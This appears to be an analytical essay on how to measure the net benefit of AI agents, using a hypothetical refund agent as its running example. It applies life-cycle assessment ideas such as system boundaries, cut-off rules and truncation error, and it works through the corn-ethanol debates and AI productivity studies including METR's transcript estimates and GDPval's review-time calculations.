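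METR listed several ways to redesign the experiment, including running shorter and better-paid trials, randomizing developers instead of tasks, and giving everyone a fixed task. It has since piloted a version of the last. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, a script that further trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

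Fixing the task prevents participants from withholding the tasks that suit AI best, and nobody has to work without AI because the baseline is another agent. That baseline is right for a company deciding whether to upgrade. But a company deciding whether to use an agent at all would have to multiply the 1.8 by the gain from Opus 4.6 over unaided work, on the same task and to the same standard. That gain is hard to measure because developers have become reluctant to work unaided. The measurement also counts only people's active time, so it leaves out the agents' computing costs.

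### Estimating the baseline from the finished work

When nobody will work without AI, researchers can still estimate how long the finished work would have taken without it. METR did this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, METR divided the estimated time without AI by the time spent with it. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

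GPT-5 estimated the time without AI by reading compressed transcripts and judging how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its instructions gave no credit for work the user rejected or abandoned, or for setting up the agent. METR measured the time with AI by adding up every ten-minute window in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. Failed requests therefore added time to the denominator but nothing to the numerator, which is the right way to count them.

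The windows measure working time only roughly. Someone who spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing adds little or nothing to the measured time, while a single quick message can add ten minutes. The windows also leave out the time colleagues spent reviewing the result.

The estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI were also hard to check. METR had 34 human estimates to compare them with, and the model's figures were typically within a factor of two or three, usually too high. The model tended to count a task as successful unless the user complained, and it based its estimates on a general engineer, while staff mostly did work they specialised in. When several staff members estimated their own gains over a few days, every answer was lower than the transcript method's central figure.

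METR calls the factors a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because of the Cadillac tasks described in the last section, which people do only because AI makes them easy. In the checking sample, one person would not have done 3.5 of 8 code changes without AI, and those changes made up about 47% of that person's estimated hours. If those changes were worth nothing, the factor for this sample would fall by nearly half.

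The factor also applies only to the part of the day spent with the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and sits in meetings for another four. Without the agent, the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the speedup over the whole day is 2.5 times. The person with the factor of 13 also ran the most agents at once, more than two on average. The high factor may reflect a real gain from parallel work, or the extra tasks may have been less valuable, and the transcripts aren't enough to tell which.

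Epoch AI, a research group, adapted the method to the engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It looked at merged code changes by 41 core contributors to the public Codex codebase between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up each person's hours for each day.

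In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these working days contained changes that would have taken at least 24 hours by hand, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The 2.0% figure is weak because it represents two days out of 101, but the share was also only about 1% in the second half of 2025, over 1,000 days.

No engineer could reach the 24-hour mark alone, so Epoch AI did not need to know how long people worked. But without a record of hours spent, the data cannot be used to calculate time saved, let alone net benefit. Epoch AI also assigned work to days by the dates on which people saved their code, so an engineer who spent four days on something and saved it all on Friday could appear to have done an impossible amount of work that day.

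The three models ranked the changes almost identically, but on the median change the highest estimate of hours was 2.5 times the lowest. Their agreement about which tasks are larger is therefore weak evidence that the hours are right. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

For a company, I would trust the transcript method mainly to show change over time. It would be unnecessary for the refund agent because clerks still know how to decide claims, the company has records of how long that took, and randomly assigning each claim to the agent or a clerk would cost the company very little.

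### What belongs to a product, and what changes if someone chooses it

Even with a good estimate of the hours saved, we still have to work out what they are worth. LCA has a related problem, which its two kinds handle differently. Attributional LCA describes a product's burdens as they stand, while consequential LCA describes how burdens would change in response to a decision.

An attributional assessment of a hand dryer usually uses the grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. A consequential one usually uses the emissions rate of whichever power station would produce more if people bought more dryers. If the grid is mostly hydroelectric but a gas plant meets any extra demand, the consequential figure is much higher.

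Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022), in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*, doubt that the boundary between attributional and consequential assessment is as sharp as people assume. Practitioners disagree even about which kind an environmental label needs, since a label describes a product but is also meant to influence what people buy. Finnveden and colleagues also reject the idea that attributional assessments of every product would add up to the world's total impact, because the same diesel would be counted in the assessments of the fuel, the truck and the waste service that runs the truck.

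Saved hours can be counted several times in the same way. On the narrow boundary, the refund agent frees 333 clerk-hours a month. The refund department, the IT team that connected the agent and the vendor may each report all 333. Each report is reasonable on its own, but adding them gives about 1,000 saved hours a month, when the clerks had spent only 333 on refunds.

Net benefit is a consequential measure, because its baseline is what would have happened without the agent. Yet people often estimate that baseline with attributional prices, multiplying hours by an average hourly cost. Corn ethanol shows how misleading this substitution can be.

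An attributional assessment of ethanol covers growing the corn, making the fuel and burning it, with a credit for the carbon dioxide that the corn absorbs. By this measure, corn ethanol caused about 20% less greenhouse gas than petrol. In 2008 Timothy Searchinger and colleagues argued in *Science* that using American corn for fuel raises crop prices, which leads farmers around the world to clear forest and grassland to grow more. Once they included the carbon from that clearing, which the attributional assessment had left out, ethanol nearly doubled emissions over 30 years compared with petrol, and it would take 167 years to make up for the carbon released.

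Michael Wang and Zia Haq replied that Searchinger's estimate assumed far more corn ethanol than US law then supported. In 2010 Thomas Hertel and colleagues allowed for more market responses and for the animal feed that distilleries also produce. They estimated emissions from land-use change at 27 grams per megajoule of fuel, about a quarter of Searchinger's figure but still enough to cancel ethanol's advantage. In 2021 Melissa Scully and colleagues estimated them at about 4 grams. A year later Tyler Lark and colleagues concluded from changes in American farmland that corn ethanol was probably at least 24% more carbon-intensive than petrol, but Farzad Taheripour and others disputed their land-use and soil-carbon estimates.

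The estimates vary so much because nobody can observe how farmland would have been used without the ethanol policy. Researchers have to model how millions of farmers would have behaved. The attributional figure was easier to calculate but no safer, because it rested on an unstated assumption that the policy had no effect on land. The same holds for an agent. One proposed convention is to state the hours saved, the assumed use of those hours and the resulting value separately, so that a reader can change the assumption.

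### Whether anyone uses the saved time

The 333 hours are roughly what two clerks work in a month. The value of those hours depends on what the company does next, as these invented cases show. All the cases use the narrow boundary, which leaves out the cost of checking and supervision.

| What happens to the 333 hours | Value | Saving after the agent's $500 bill |
|---|---|---|
| The clerks stay and have nothing else to do | $0 | −$500 |
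| Half of the time goes to other work worth $45 an hour | $7,500 | $7,000 |
| The company employs two fewer clerks | $15,000 | $14,500 |
| The company stops paying for overtime at $60 an hour | $20,000 | $19,500 |

The usual calculation corresponds to the third case, and even there it overstates the savings at first, because the $45 includes costs such as office space that don't fall as soon as a clerk leaves. The fourth case shows that hours can also be worth more than their average cost. Time freed five or ten minutes at a time is harder to use than two whole posts.

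Saved time also has no effect on the final output if the work then waits for somebody else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare the change at firms after they adopted AI coding tools with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the later adopters to estimate what would have happened without the tools, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

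Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Part of this extra work is the reviewer time that METR did not measure. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar gap, in which developers with AI tools write much more code but their releases of new software do not rise as much.

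### What a company's revenue can show

If saved time turns into something valuable, perhaps it should appear in a company's accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI published a study of its business customers that seemed to test this. *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026, in *Fortune*) reported no statistically significant correlation between revenue per employee and how much employees used AI. A later correction made clear that the revenue figures were from before the employees began using ChatGPT.

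In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff, to the finances of American public companies. In the analysis that Forlini describes, they used the previous year's revenue per employee to predict the current year's use of ChatGPT. They found no significant relationship with any of their four measures of use, which included messages per employee and the share of employees active each week. So companies that already earned more per employee did not clearly use ChatGPT more once they had it. The analysis can't show whether using ChatGPT raised revenue, because the revenue came first.

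One comparison in the same study looks more favourable to AI. Companies that used ChatGPT most heavily had higher revenue per employee in 2025 than light users or companies without an account, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for industry and size. But the researchers also found that companies that already had higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT. Higher revenue may lead companies to use ChatGPT more, using it may raise their revenue, or good management may cause both. Chatterji and colleagues, who are OpenAI staff and academics paid by OpenAI as contractors, describe these results as associations and say that they did not measure effects on productivity.

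A stronger test would follow revenue after adoption and compare it with revenue at similar companies that adopted later, as Chen and Stratton did for software. Even then, revenue per employee would be a poor measure for most single agents. The median adopter in the study had revenue of about $2.3 billion a year. The refund agent's supposed saving of $174,000 a year is less than a hundredth of 1% of that, and a cost saving would not raise revenue. Revenue per employee would stay the same if the company kept its two clerks. Dismissing them would raise the ratio slightly, even if the agent's mistakes cost more than the clerks' pay.

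## Choosing which costs to include and which to leave out

The refund company has a full baseline of $17,375 a month and now needs a matching total for the agent. It can't count every cost, because the clerk who checks decisions needs a manager, and the manager needs a payroll department. It can list every step that a person or machine performs, estimate the cost of each roughly, and then decide which to measure carefully and which to drop. If it started from the invoices, it would count only the agent's $500 bill, which is how the 97% saving came about.

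### Mapping the work

The map begins with the request, here a customer's claim, and continues past the accepted decision to what people do with it afterwards. One way to draw it is to follow a few real claims, including one that a checker rejected and one that a customer disputed, and ask everyone who handled them what they did. Following only claims that went smoothly would miss the callbacks, because a different team answers the phone.

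| Step | Who does it | Rough estimate | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the policy, connect and test the agent | IT and refund staff | $36,000 over 24 months | $1,500 |
| Decide 1,000 claims | Agent | $0.50 each | $500 |
| Instruct and watch the agent | Supervisor | 20 hours | $900 |
| Check every decision | Clerks | 5 minutes each | $3,750 |
| Redo 170 rejected decisions | Clerks | 20 minutes each | $2,550 |
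| Take 60 extra callbacks | Customer service | 10 minutes each | $450 |
| Bear 30 wrong decisions that pass the check | Company | $100 each | $3,000 |
| Total | | | $12,650 |

On these estimates the net benefit is $4,725 a month. The company needs to map the clerks' process as well as the agent's, so that it can leave out costs that are the same in both, such as the payment processor's fee.

Rough estimates come first because they show where careful measurement is worth the trouble. In *A system boundary identification method for life cycle assessment*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used a similar idea on a colour television. They added processes to the assessment one at a time and recalculated the environmental impact after each. Eventually the total grew only slowly, and their rules use this flattening to decide where to stop. The total in the refund table also levels off. When the items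 are added from largest to smallest, the last two each add about 4%. But a flat curve describes only the items on the list, so it would have looked just as flat if nobody had thought of the callbacks.

### What two published models include

*ACEM*, the cost model for software agents, and the net-value formula in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* include different costs. Applying both to the refund agent shows how much this difference matters, although neither was designed for refunds.

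| Cost of the refund agent | *ACEM* | Net-value formula |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost, $500 | Yes | Yes |
| Verification, $3,750 | Yes, as review | Yes, as oversight |
| Correction, $2,550 | Yes, as rework | Probably, as handling exceptions |
| Supervision, $900 | Only as extra reviews | Yes, as oversight |
| Set-up, $1,500 | No | No |
| Callbacks, $450 | No | Perhaps, as expected loss |
| Wrong decisions that pass, $3,000 | No | Yes, as expected loss |
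| Amount counted | $6,800 | $10,700 to $11,150 |

*ACEM* would count little more than half of the agent's cost, which would give a net benefit of $10,575 against the full baseline, more than twice the $4,725. This is partly because *ACEM* estimates the cost of producing software and leaves out what happens after someone accepts it. The missing term for planning is more of a problem, because *ACEM* assumes that somebody has already broken the project into tasks. In one of its illustrative examples, a complex feature costs $35.48 in model usage and $117.50 in human review and repair. If an engineer at the same $50 an hour spent two hours specifying the feature, that would add $100, nearly three times the cost of the model usage.

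*ACEM* also requires a pilot before anyone can use it. To fill in its full table of constants, a company should run at least three tasks for each of 30 combinations of work type and difficulty, or at least 90 in total. The pilot is another set-up cost, and the model doesn't include it. The paper allows for a much smaller table, and its constants have no numerical values yet because nobody has tested the model on real projects.

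The net-value formula is closer to the full count. Its oversight term covers approvals, exceptions and audits, and its expected-loss term covers errors that people don't catch. With set-up costs left out, it would put the refund agent's net benefit at $6,225 or $6,675, depending on where the callbacks are counted. The formula's weakness is that nobody has applied it to measured data. The paper describes a bank's comparison of ten agent platforms, but the bank scored them on demonstrations and used the vendors' cost figures. The paper calls the formula a hypothesis and says the values of its terms have to come from a pilot.

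### Cut-off rules and the items nobody measured

Both models leave items out by design, without testing whether they are small. LCA has explicit rules for what can be left out. ISO 14044, the companion to ISO 14040 with the detailed requirements, allows assessors to base a cut-off on mass, energy or environmental significance. Under a mass rule, assessors might include enough inputs to cover 95% of the product's weight, and an energy rule works the same way with energy use. The environmental significance criterion brings back inputs that are light but harmful, such as a few grams of a toxic solvent. The percentages apply to the inputs taken together, so assessors can't leave out many inputs just because each one is small.

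For an agent, hours and money can replace mass and energy as criteria for which costs to include, and the consequences of a failure can replace environmental significance.

Any such rule is difficult to apply, because an assessor cannot tell that an item is below 5% of the total without knowing both the item and the total, and a complete total would make the cut-off unnecessary. Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004) point out in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* that practitioners have often never assessed the processes they exclude, so "their negligibility cannot be guaranteed". They add that when studies have been able to estimate the excluded processes, these could contribute as much as the included ones.

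The objection applies most to an assessor who drops an item without looking at it, because it is often possible to put an upper limit on a cost without measuring it. Suppose phone records show that customer service spent 40 hours last month on all refund calls. The callbacks caused by the agent can't have cost more than $1,800, whatever share of those calls they made up. If the limit were $50, the company could leave the item out. But $1,800 is 38% of the net benefit, so someone should listen to a sample of the calls.

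### How large the missing part is

Truncation error is the amount by which a total is wrong because the assessor left items outside the boundary. Researchers have tried to estimate it with input-output tables, the national statistics that record what each industry buys from every other industry. These tables cover the whole economy but in little detail, and one row may stand for all of agriculture. An ordinary process-based life cycle assessment (LCA) describes the steps it includes in detail but omits the rest. Hybrid LCA uses the detailed data where they exist and fills the gaps with estimates from the tables.

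Manfred Lenzen estimated in 2001 that truncation errors could reach 50%, but later work made their size look less certain. In *Truncation error estimates in process life cycle assessment using input-output analysis* (2018), Ward, Wenz and colleagues modelled the error in several ways on the same data and found that the choice of method could change the estimate significantly. They also found that stricter cut-off rules reduced the error only a little.

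*Many a mickle makes a muckle*, an earlier conference abstract by Ward, Minx and colleagues from the same group, reports that for carbon dioxide emissions in the United States, leaving out particular sectors, such as services, led to errors of up to 20%. Changing the threshold rules raised existing estimates by 10 percentage points on average. Stricter rules probably help so little because they apply only to processes an assessor can see. Lowering a threshold from 5% to 1%, for example, does not add a category that is missing from the database.

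A company may time human checks of its agents' work to the second and still omit the cost of callbacks. Looking for missing categories of cost, for example by asking the customer service and legal teams whether anything has changed, is probably more useful than lowering the threshold for including a cost.

### Filling the gap with averages

Suh and colleagues favoured hybrid methods as the way out. Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, objected that a complete but coarse estimate can be further from the truth than an incomplete one. They invented an economy with five products (corn, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn) so that they could calculate the true answer, which was 3.55 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram of popcorn. They then made two mistakes on purpose:

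- Leaving out the corn gave 2.36 kg, which is 33.7% too low.
- Filling the gap with an average for agriculture gave 5.87 kg, which is 65.3% too high.

The average was poor because it mixed corn, which emits 2 kg per kilogram in the field, with wheat, which emits 7 kg. When Yang and colleagues gave wheat the same 2 kg as corn, the hybrid estimate became the better one. They also proved that input-output and process models give identical results when they have the same level of detail, so the problem comes from the averaging, not the tables themselves.

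Francesco Pomponi and Lenzen replied in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results* (2018). They accepted the mathematics but argued that the invented popcorn economy was unlike any real one. Its industries bought too little from one another, so hardly any emissions lay far up the supply chain. They measured how connected each economy was with the dominant eigenvalue, which is higher when industries depend more heavily on each other's output. It was 0.12 in the popcorn economy, compared with 0.39 in Rwanda, 0.71 in the United States and 0.82 in Italy. Ignoring everything from the third layer of suppliers upwards would miss less than 1% of emissions in the popcorn economy and about 41% in their more connected version.

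Their direct comparison of the two errors is less convincing. For the more connected economy, they report a truncation error of 70.8% and an averaging error of 70.0%. But the accepted manuscript gives emissions of 8.78 kg for the true answer, 2.35 kg for the truncated model and 15.93 kg for the averaged one. Those figures imply errors of 73% and 81%, which would make the averaged model less accurate than the truncated one. Their argument about real economies doesn't depend on this example and is still a good reason to expect large omissions in practice. Another is a finding they cite that services such as insurance and accounting produced 5% of US emissions directly but accounted for 38% of the life-cycle emissions of what Americans consumed.

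Neither side shows that one method is always better. The better choice depends on how closely the average matches the missing item. Suppose the refund company has no count of the agent's callbacks but knows that, across the business, one order in four leads to a ten-minute call. Applying that rate to 1,000 claims gives 250 calls and a cost of $1,875. The true cost is $450, so the average is wrong by $1,425, about three times the $450 error from leaving the callbacks out. An average hourly wage would cause little error if the clerks all earn about the same.

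In a later exchange, Yang and Heijungs urged LCA researchers to work on more realistic models of the economy instead of more complete boundaries. Schaubroeck (2019) replied in *Both completing system boundaries and realistic modeling of the economy* that the need for realism is no reason to stop completing boundaries. For an agent, realism includes how people behave, such as whether clerks check less carefully after a month of correct decisions, which cannot be captured by adding more steps to the boundary.

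### The corn-ethanol energy dispute

Truncation usually changes the size of a result, but sometimes it changes the sign. Apart from the argument over land use, researchers spent years disputing whether corn ethanol contains more energy than it takes to make. The usual measure is the energy return, which is the energy in a litre of ethanol divided by the nonrenewable energy used to produce it. A return below 1 means that making the fuel uses more fossil and nuclear energy than the fuel contains.

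In 2005, David Pimentel and Tad Patzek put the energy return on corn ethanol below 1, while Seungdo Kim and Bruce Dale put it well above 1. In *Ethanol's Energy Return on Investment* (2006), Hammerschlag converted six corn-ethanol studies to the same units and definitions. Five gave returns between 1.29 and 1.65, and Pimentel and Patzek's gave 0.84. Only Pimentel and Patzek had counted the energy labourers consume in their own lives and the energy used to make capital equipment. They also assumed high energy use for fertiliser, seed and electricity.

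The studies also differed in how they treated by-products. An ethanol plant turns the starch in corn into fuel and sells what remains, mainly as a protein-rich animal feed called distillers' grains. Some of the energy used should therefore be assigned to the feed. Pimentel and Patzek assigned it less than 7%, while the other two teams that looked separately at this type of plant assigned it 18 to 25%.

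*Ethanol Can Contribute to Energy and Environmental Goals* (Farrell et al., *Science*, 2006) evaluated six studies and concluded that those reporting negative net energy had "incorrectly ignored coproducts and used some obsolete data". "Ignored" is too strong for Pimentel and Patzek's 2005 paper, which gave coproducts a small credit. According to Grist's *Ethanol decent on efficiency but not on greenhouse gases, study finds*, Farrell's team found a net energy gain of about 20%. Pimentel replied that the team had left out farm machinery and overvalued the coproducts.

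Hammerschlag's figures make it possible to test which boundary choice mattered most, by changing one at a time.

| Calculation | Energy return |
|---|---|
| Pimentel and Patzek's figures | 0.84 |
| Without their other farm supplies, which would include labour, machinery and seed | 0.94 |
| With a 25% share for by-products | 1.05 |
| With both changes | 1.17 |
| Kim and Dale's figures | 1.62 |
| Kim and Dale's figures with a 7% share for by-products | 1.31 |

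The by-product share alone turns Pimentel and Patzek's loss into a small gain, but removing labour and machinery does not. Kim and Dale's result stays positive either way, so some of the gap between the two results must come from the input data rather than the boundary.

Dale and Pimentel, who had been opponents, reached a similar view when they went through their earlier papers line by line in Hall, Dale and Pimentel's *Seeking to Understand the Reasons for Different Energy Return on Investment (EROI)* (2011). They attributed about half of the gap between their estimates to by-products, a third to different figures for the energy in each input, and about 15% to Pimentel and Patzek's longer list of inputs. They still disagreed about the by-products. Distillers' grains replace soybean meal in cattle feed, so their energy credit depends on the energy needed to make the meal. Dale objected that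 Pimentel had counted the energy for growing soybeans but not for extracting their oil and drying what was left.

Counting the energy for machinery could change the sign of an energy balance that was close to zero. *Ethanol's energy contribution*, in Oil & Gas Journal, took a positive estimate from the US Department of Agriculture and substituted a higher figure for the energy used to distribute the fuel, which left a balance of 0.02. Adding half of Pimentel's estimate of the energy for new machinery and plants then made the balance negative.

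Ethanol's energy return can be compared with petrol's as well as with 1, because a driver who doesn't buy ethanol will usually buy petrol. Hammerschlag calculated a return of 0.76 for petrol, counting the crude oil that becomes petrol as an input. Even Pimentel and Patzek's figure of 0.84 for ethanol is higher. The petrol figure excludes labour and machinery, which theirs includes, but including them would only lower it further. In *Energy Returns on Ethanol Production* (2006), a letter to *Science*, critics objected to a comparison of the two fuels by Farrell and colleagues, saying they had misunderstood the energy return, which is a measure of productivity.

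If the agent's written reasons for each decision saved the refund company's fraud team 30 hours a month, the company would have to decide whether to count that by-product. At $45 an hour, the saving would be $1,350 a month, or 29% of the net benefit, so leaving it out would distort the result more than leaving out the callbacks. A cut-off rule should therefore apply to benefits as strictly as to costs.

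### Whether to count people's time

LCA researchers have never agreed on whether to count labour. The case for counting it, as Pimentel and Patzek do, is that farms can't run without workers, who need food, housing and transport. The case against is that people would eat and heat their homes whether or not they grew corn. Hall, Dale and Pimentel list labour among the items on which agreement "tends to evaporate". They conclude that no single boundary is right but that studies must share one before they can be compared, and they recommend a standard calculation with each addition stated separately.

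A company has an easier starting point, because it pays for each hour. But a manager can make the same argument in another form, by saying that checking costs nothing because the clerks are on salary anyway. If so, the time the agent saves is free too. With all staff time priced at zero, the baseline falls to the $2,000 cost of the clerks' mistakes, while the agent still costs $500 to run and $3,000 in mistakes. The agent then loses $1,500 a month before any set-up cost. Pricing the saved hours at $45 and the checking hours at zero would make the agent look excellent, but no consistent view of what an hour is worth would justify it.

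### Setting the cut-off against the difference

If the company left out every cost below 5% of the agent's total cost, or $632.50, it would drop the callbacks ($450) and the agent's running cost ($500). It would then be assessing the agent as though it were free to run. *ACEM* similarly allows users to ignore the cost of the language model on simple tasks where it is 1 or 2% of the total.

Together the two items are 7.5% of the agent's cost, which sounds tolerable. But leaving them out raises the net benefit from $4,725 to $5,675, an error of 20%. The callbacks alone are 3.6% of the cost and 9.5% of the net benefit. The relation is simple:

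$$\text{relative error in } N = f \times \frac{T}{N}$$

Here $T$ is the agent's total cost, $N$ is the net benefit and $f$ is the share of $T$ that the assessor left out. For the refund agent, $T/N$ is about 2.7, so the relative error in the net benefit is about 2.7 times the share of cost omitted. If each check took ten minutes instead of five, the net benefit would be only $975 and $T/N$ would be nearly 17. Leaving out the same $950 would then almost double the result, to $1,925.

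One proposed convention is to base the cut-off on the difference between the alternatives. At 5% of the net benefit, the limit for the refund agent is $236, so every item in the table is included. A cut-off based on totals would be safe if the omissions on both sides cancelled, and sometimes they partly do. Applying the 5% rule for totals to the baseline too would also drop the $375 for spot-checks, reducing the error from 20% to 12%. But the industrial ecologist Guillaume Majeau-Bettez notes that truncation adds uncertainty to comparisons between products whose supply chains differ, and an agent's supply chain has little in common with a clerk's.

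One problem with the proposal is that the company doesn't know the net benefit until it finishes measuring. It therefore has to start from a rough figure, as in the table, and revise the limit as the figure changes. If the checks turn out to take eight minutes, the company may have to restore an item that it dropped when the net benefit looked like $4,725. This adds work, but LCA assessors also return to earlier phases when the results surprise them.

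A net benefit near zero is a more serious problem, because a 5% threshold would then require the company to count almost everything. The refund agent's net benefit falls to about zero when each check takes 11.3 minutes. The company could instead name the smallest monthly gain that would persuade it to change how it works, say $1,000, and use that figure in place of the estimated difference whenever the estimate is smaller. If the omitted items could still reverse the answer, it should report that the two ways of working cost about the same.

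The limit also has to apply to the total of all omissions. Ten omitted items of $200 would each fall under a limit of $236, but they add up to $2,000, or 42% of the net benefit.

The table should include callbacks even though they are a small item, because a rough $450 is closer to the truth than leaving them out. An error of one minute in the time for each check changes the result by $750 a month, more than the cost of all the callbacks, so the company should time the checks first and doesn't need to measure callbacks precisely. But a timing error can go either way, while omitting a cost of the agent always makes the agent look better.

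Even a limit based on the difference can leave out rare, expensive failures. If the agent were likely to leak customers' details once in ten years, at a cost of $20,000, the average would be $167 a month, below the limit of $236. Yet one leak would cancel more than four months of net benefit. Such failures call for the criterion of consequence, as the toxic solvent calls for environmental significance. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats such risks separately from the sum, rejecting any platform that fails a control such as authorisation, however well it scores on everything else. The refund company could do the same for leaks and still include their average cost in the table.

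## Measuring the time spent checking and correcting the agent's work

The refund agent's largest cost is checking its work, yet many published comparisons leave out the time this takes. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is useful because its researchers published the inputs to their calculation, so a reader can change the accounting boundary and see how the result changes.

### One set of tasks under several boundaries

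The tasks in GDPval call for work products from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that the best models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It noted that these figures count only the model's running time and price, not the human oversight, iteration and integration that real workplaces need.

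The paper behind the announcement puts some of that work back. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used 220 tasks and four inputs:

- *H* is the time an expert needs to do the task, 404 minutes on average, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. The experts reported their own times, and other experts in the same occupation checked them.
- *R* is the time an expert needs to review the model's work, 109 minutes on average, which costs $86. Software logged this while experts graded the work.
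- *M* is the time the model takes. For GPT-5 the published ratios imply about 4.5 minutes and $0.76 a task.
- *w* is the win rate, the share of blind comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to the expert's. GPT-5 won 39.0%.

The narrowest boundary compares only the expert's time with the model's, which gives a ratio of $H/M$. The next adds one review, and assumes that the expert does the whole task by hand whenever the model's work loses:

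$$\text{one try} = \frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}$$

In the last version, the expert reviews the output, asks the model to try again if it isn't good enough, and does the task by hand only after *n* failures. The expected time is

$$(M+R)\,\frac{1-(1-w)^n}{w} + (1-w)^n H$$

The fraction is the average number of rounds. As *n* grows, the fraction approaches $1/w$ and the second term goes to zero, so the time approaches $(M+R)/w$ and the speed-up approaches $wH/(M+R)$. The published figures for repeated tries match this limit.

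| Model | Win rate | Model only, time | Model only, cost | One try, time | One try, cost | Repeated tries, time | Repeated tries, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 5,172x | 0.87x | 0.90x | 0.46x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1,265x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 480x | 1.08x | 1.13x | 1.28x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 474x | 1.12x | 1.18x | 1.39x | 1.63x |

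GPT-5 is 90 times faster than an expert if the boundary includes only the model's time, and 12% faster if it includes one review and the redoing of failed work. GPT-4o is 327 times faster by the first measure, but an expert who uses it takes longer than one who works without it. GPT-4o needs eight tries on average to produce a winning output, and eight reviews take about 14.5 hours. Nobody would work like that, but review time adds up quickly even when the model is cheap to run.

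The narrow ratio also ranks these models in exactly the wrong order, so a buyer who relied on it would pick GPT-4o, the weakest of them. The narrow ratio falls from 327x to 90x as the models improve, because better models spend longer on each task, while the ratio that includes review rises from 0.87x to 1.12x.

### What limits the saving

For GPT-5 with one try, the average task takes about 360 minutes, of which 4.5 go to the model, 109 to the review and 246 to redoing the work when the model's output lost. A model that finished instantly but had the same win rate would raise the speed-up only from 1.12x to 1.14x.

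The win rate matters much more. One try saves time if $M + R + (1-w)H$ is smaller than $H$, which simplifies to

$$w > \frac{M+R}{H} = \frac{113.5}{404} \approx 28\%$$

If the model's success rate is below about 28%, the expert spends more time reviewing than the model's successes save. The same threshold applies to repeated tries, because after each failure the expert again chooses between spending 113.5 minutes for a chance *w* of success and doing the task by hand in 404 minutes. So o4-mini, which succeeds 29.1% of the time, roughly breaks even. The threshold for cost is lower, at about 24%, because the average review is a smaller share of the average task's cost than of its time.

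Each percentage point of win rate saves an expert four minutes per task, nearly as long as GPT-5 takes to do the task, so it is worthwhile for a model to spend longer checking its own output. When Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions to check the layout and correctness of files before submitting them, the share of runs in which GPT-5 looked at images of its own files rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five points. By the formula above, that saves about 20 minutes of an expert's time per task.

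However, review time limits the gains. Even if a model were perfect and took no time, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each task, so the speed-up could not exceed 404/109, or 3.7x. The limit on the cost reduction is 361/86, or 4.2x. Exceeding these limits requires shorter reviews, or no review for some outputs. At the refund company, a five-minute check of work that takes 20 minutes by hand limits the speed-up to 4x.

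### Caveats in both directions

Patwardhan and colleagues point out several ways their calculation is biased against the model. The most important is that it includes time for reviewing the model's work but not the expert's, although employers commonly review both. If each human deliverable also took 109 minutes to review, the baseline would be 513 minutes. With one try of GPT-5, the total would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 513, or about 426 minutes. The speed-up would rise from 1.12x to 1.20x, and the minutes saved per task would almost double, from 44 to 87.

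They also note that repeated tries should go better than the formula assumes, because an expert who has seen one failure can adjust the request and will review the next attempt faster. The formula assumes that the expert starts from scratch after every loss, which is often unnecessary. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new rater thought the model's work was better. If a company redid only the bad and catastrophic work, it would redo about 18% of tasks instead of 61%, and the speed-up would be about 2.2x. But the company would then be accepting work that the graders thought was worse than the expert's, so the comparison would no longer hold quality constant.

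The calculation favors the model in other ways too. Roughly 3% of the rated losses, or a little under 2% of all GPT-5's outputs, were catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The calculation gives these failures no cost beyond redoing the work. If reviewers miss one in ten of them, about one task in 550 ends in a catastrophic mistake, and the $54 that one try saves per task disappears if such a mistake costs about $30,000 on average. The experts presumably make some catastrophic mistakes too, but the paper doesn't report how many.

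The calculation also appears to apply the same win rate to tasks of every length, since the four averages alone reproduce the published 1.12x. But models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. In a hypothetical example, a model wins 60% of the time on a 100-minute task and 20% of the time on a 700-minute task. Using the averages, 400 minutes and a 40% win rate, gives 240 minutes of redoing per task. The real figure is 300, because the model fails more often on the long task. The published speed-ups are therefore probably somewhat too high.

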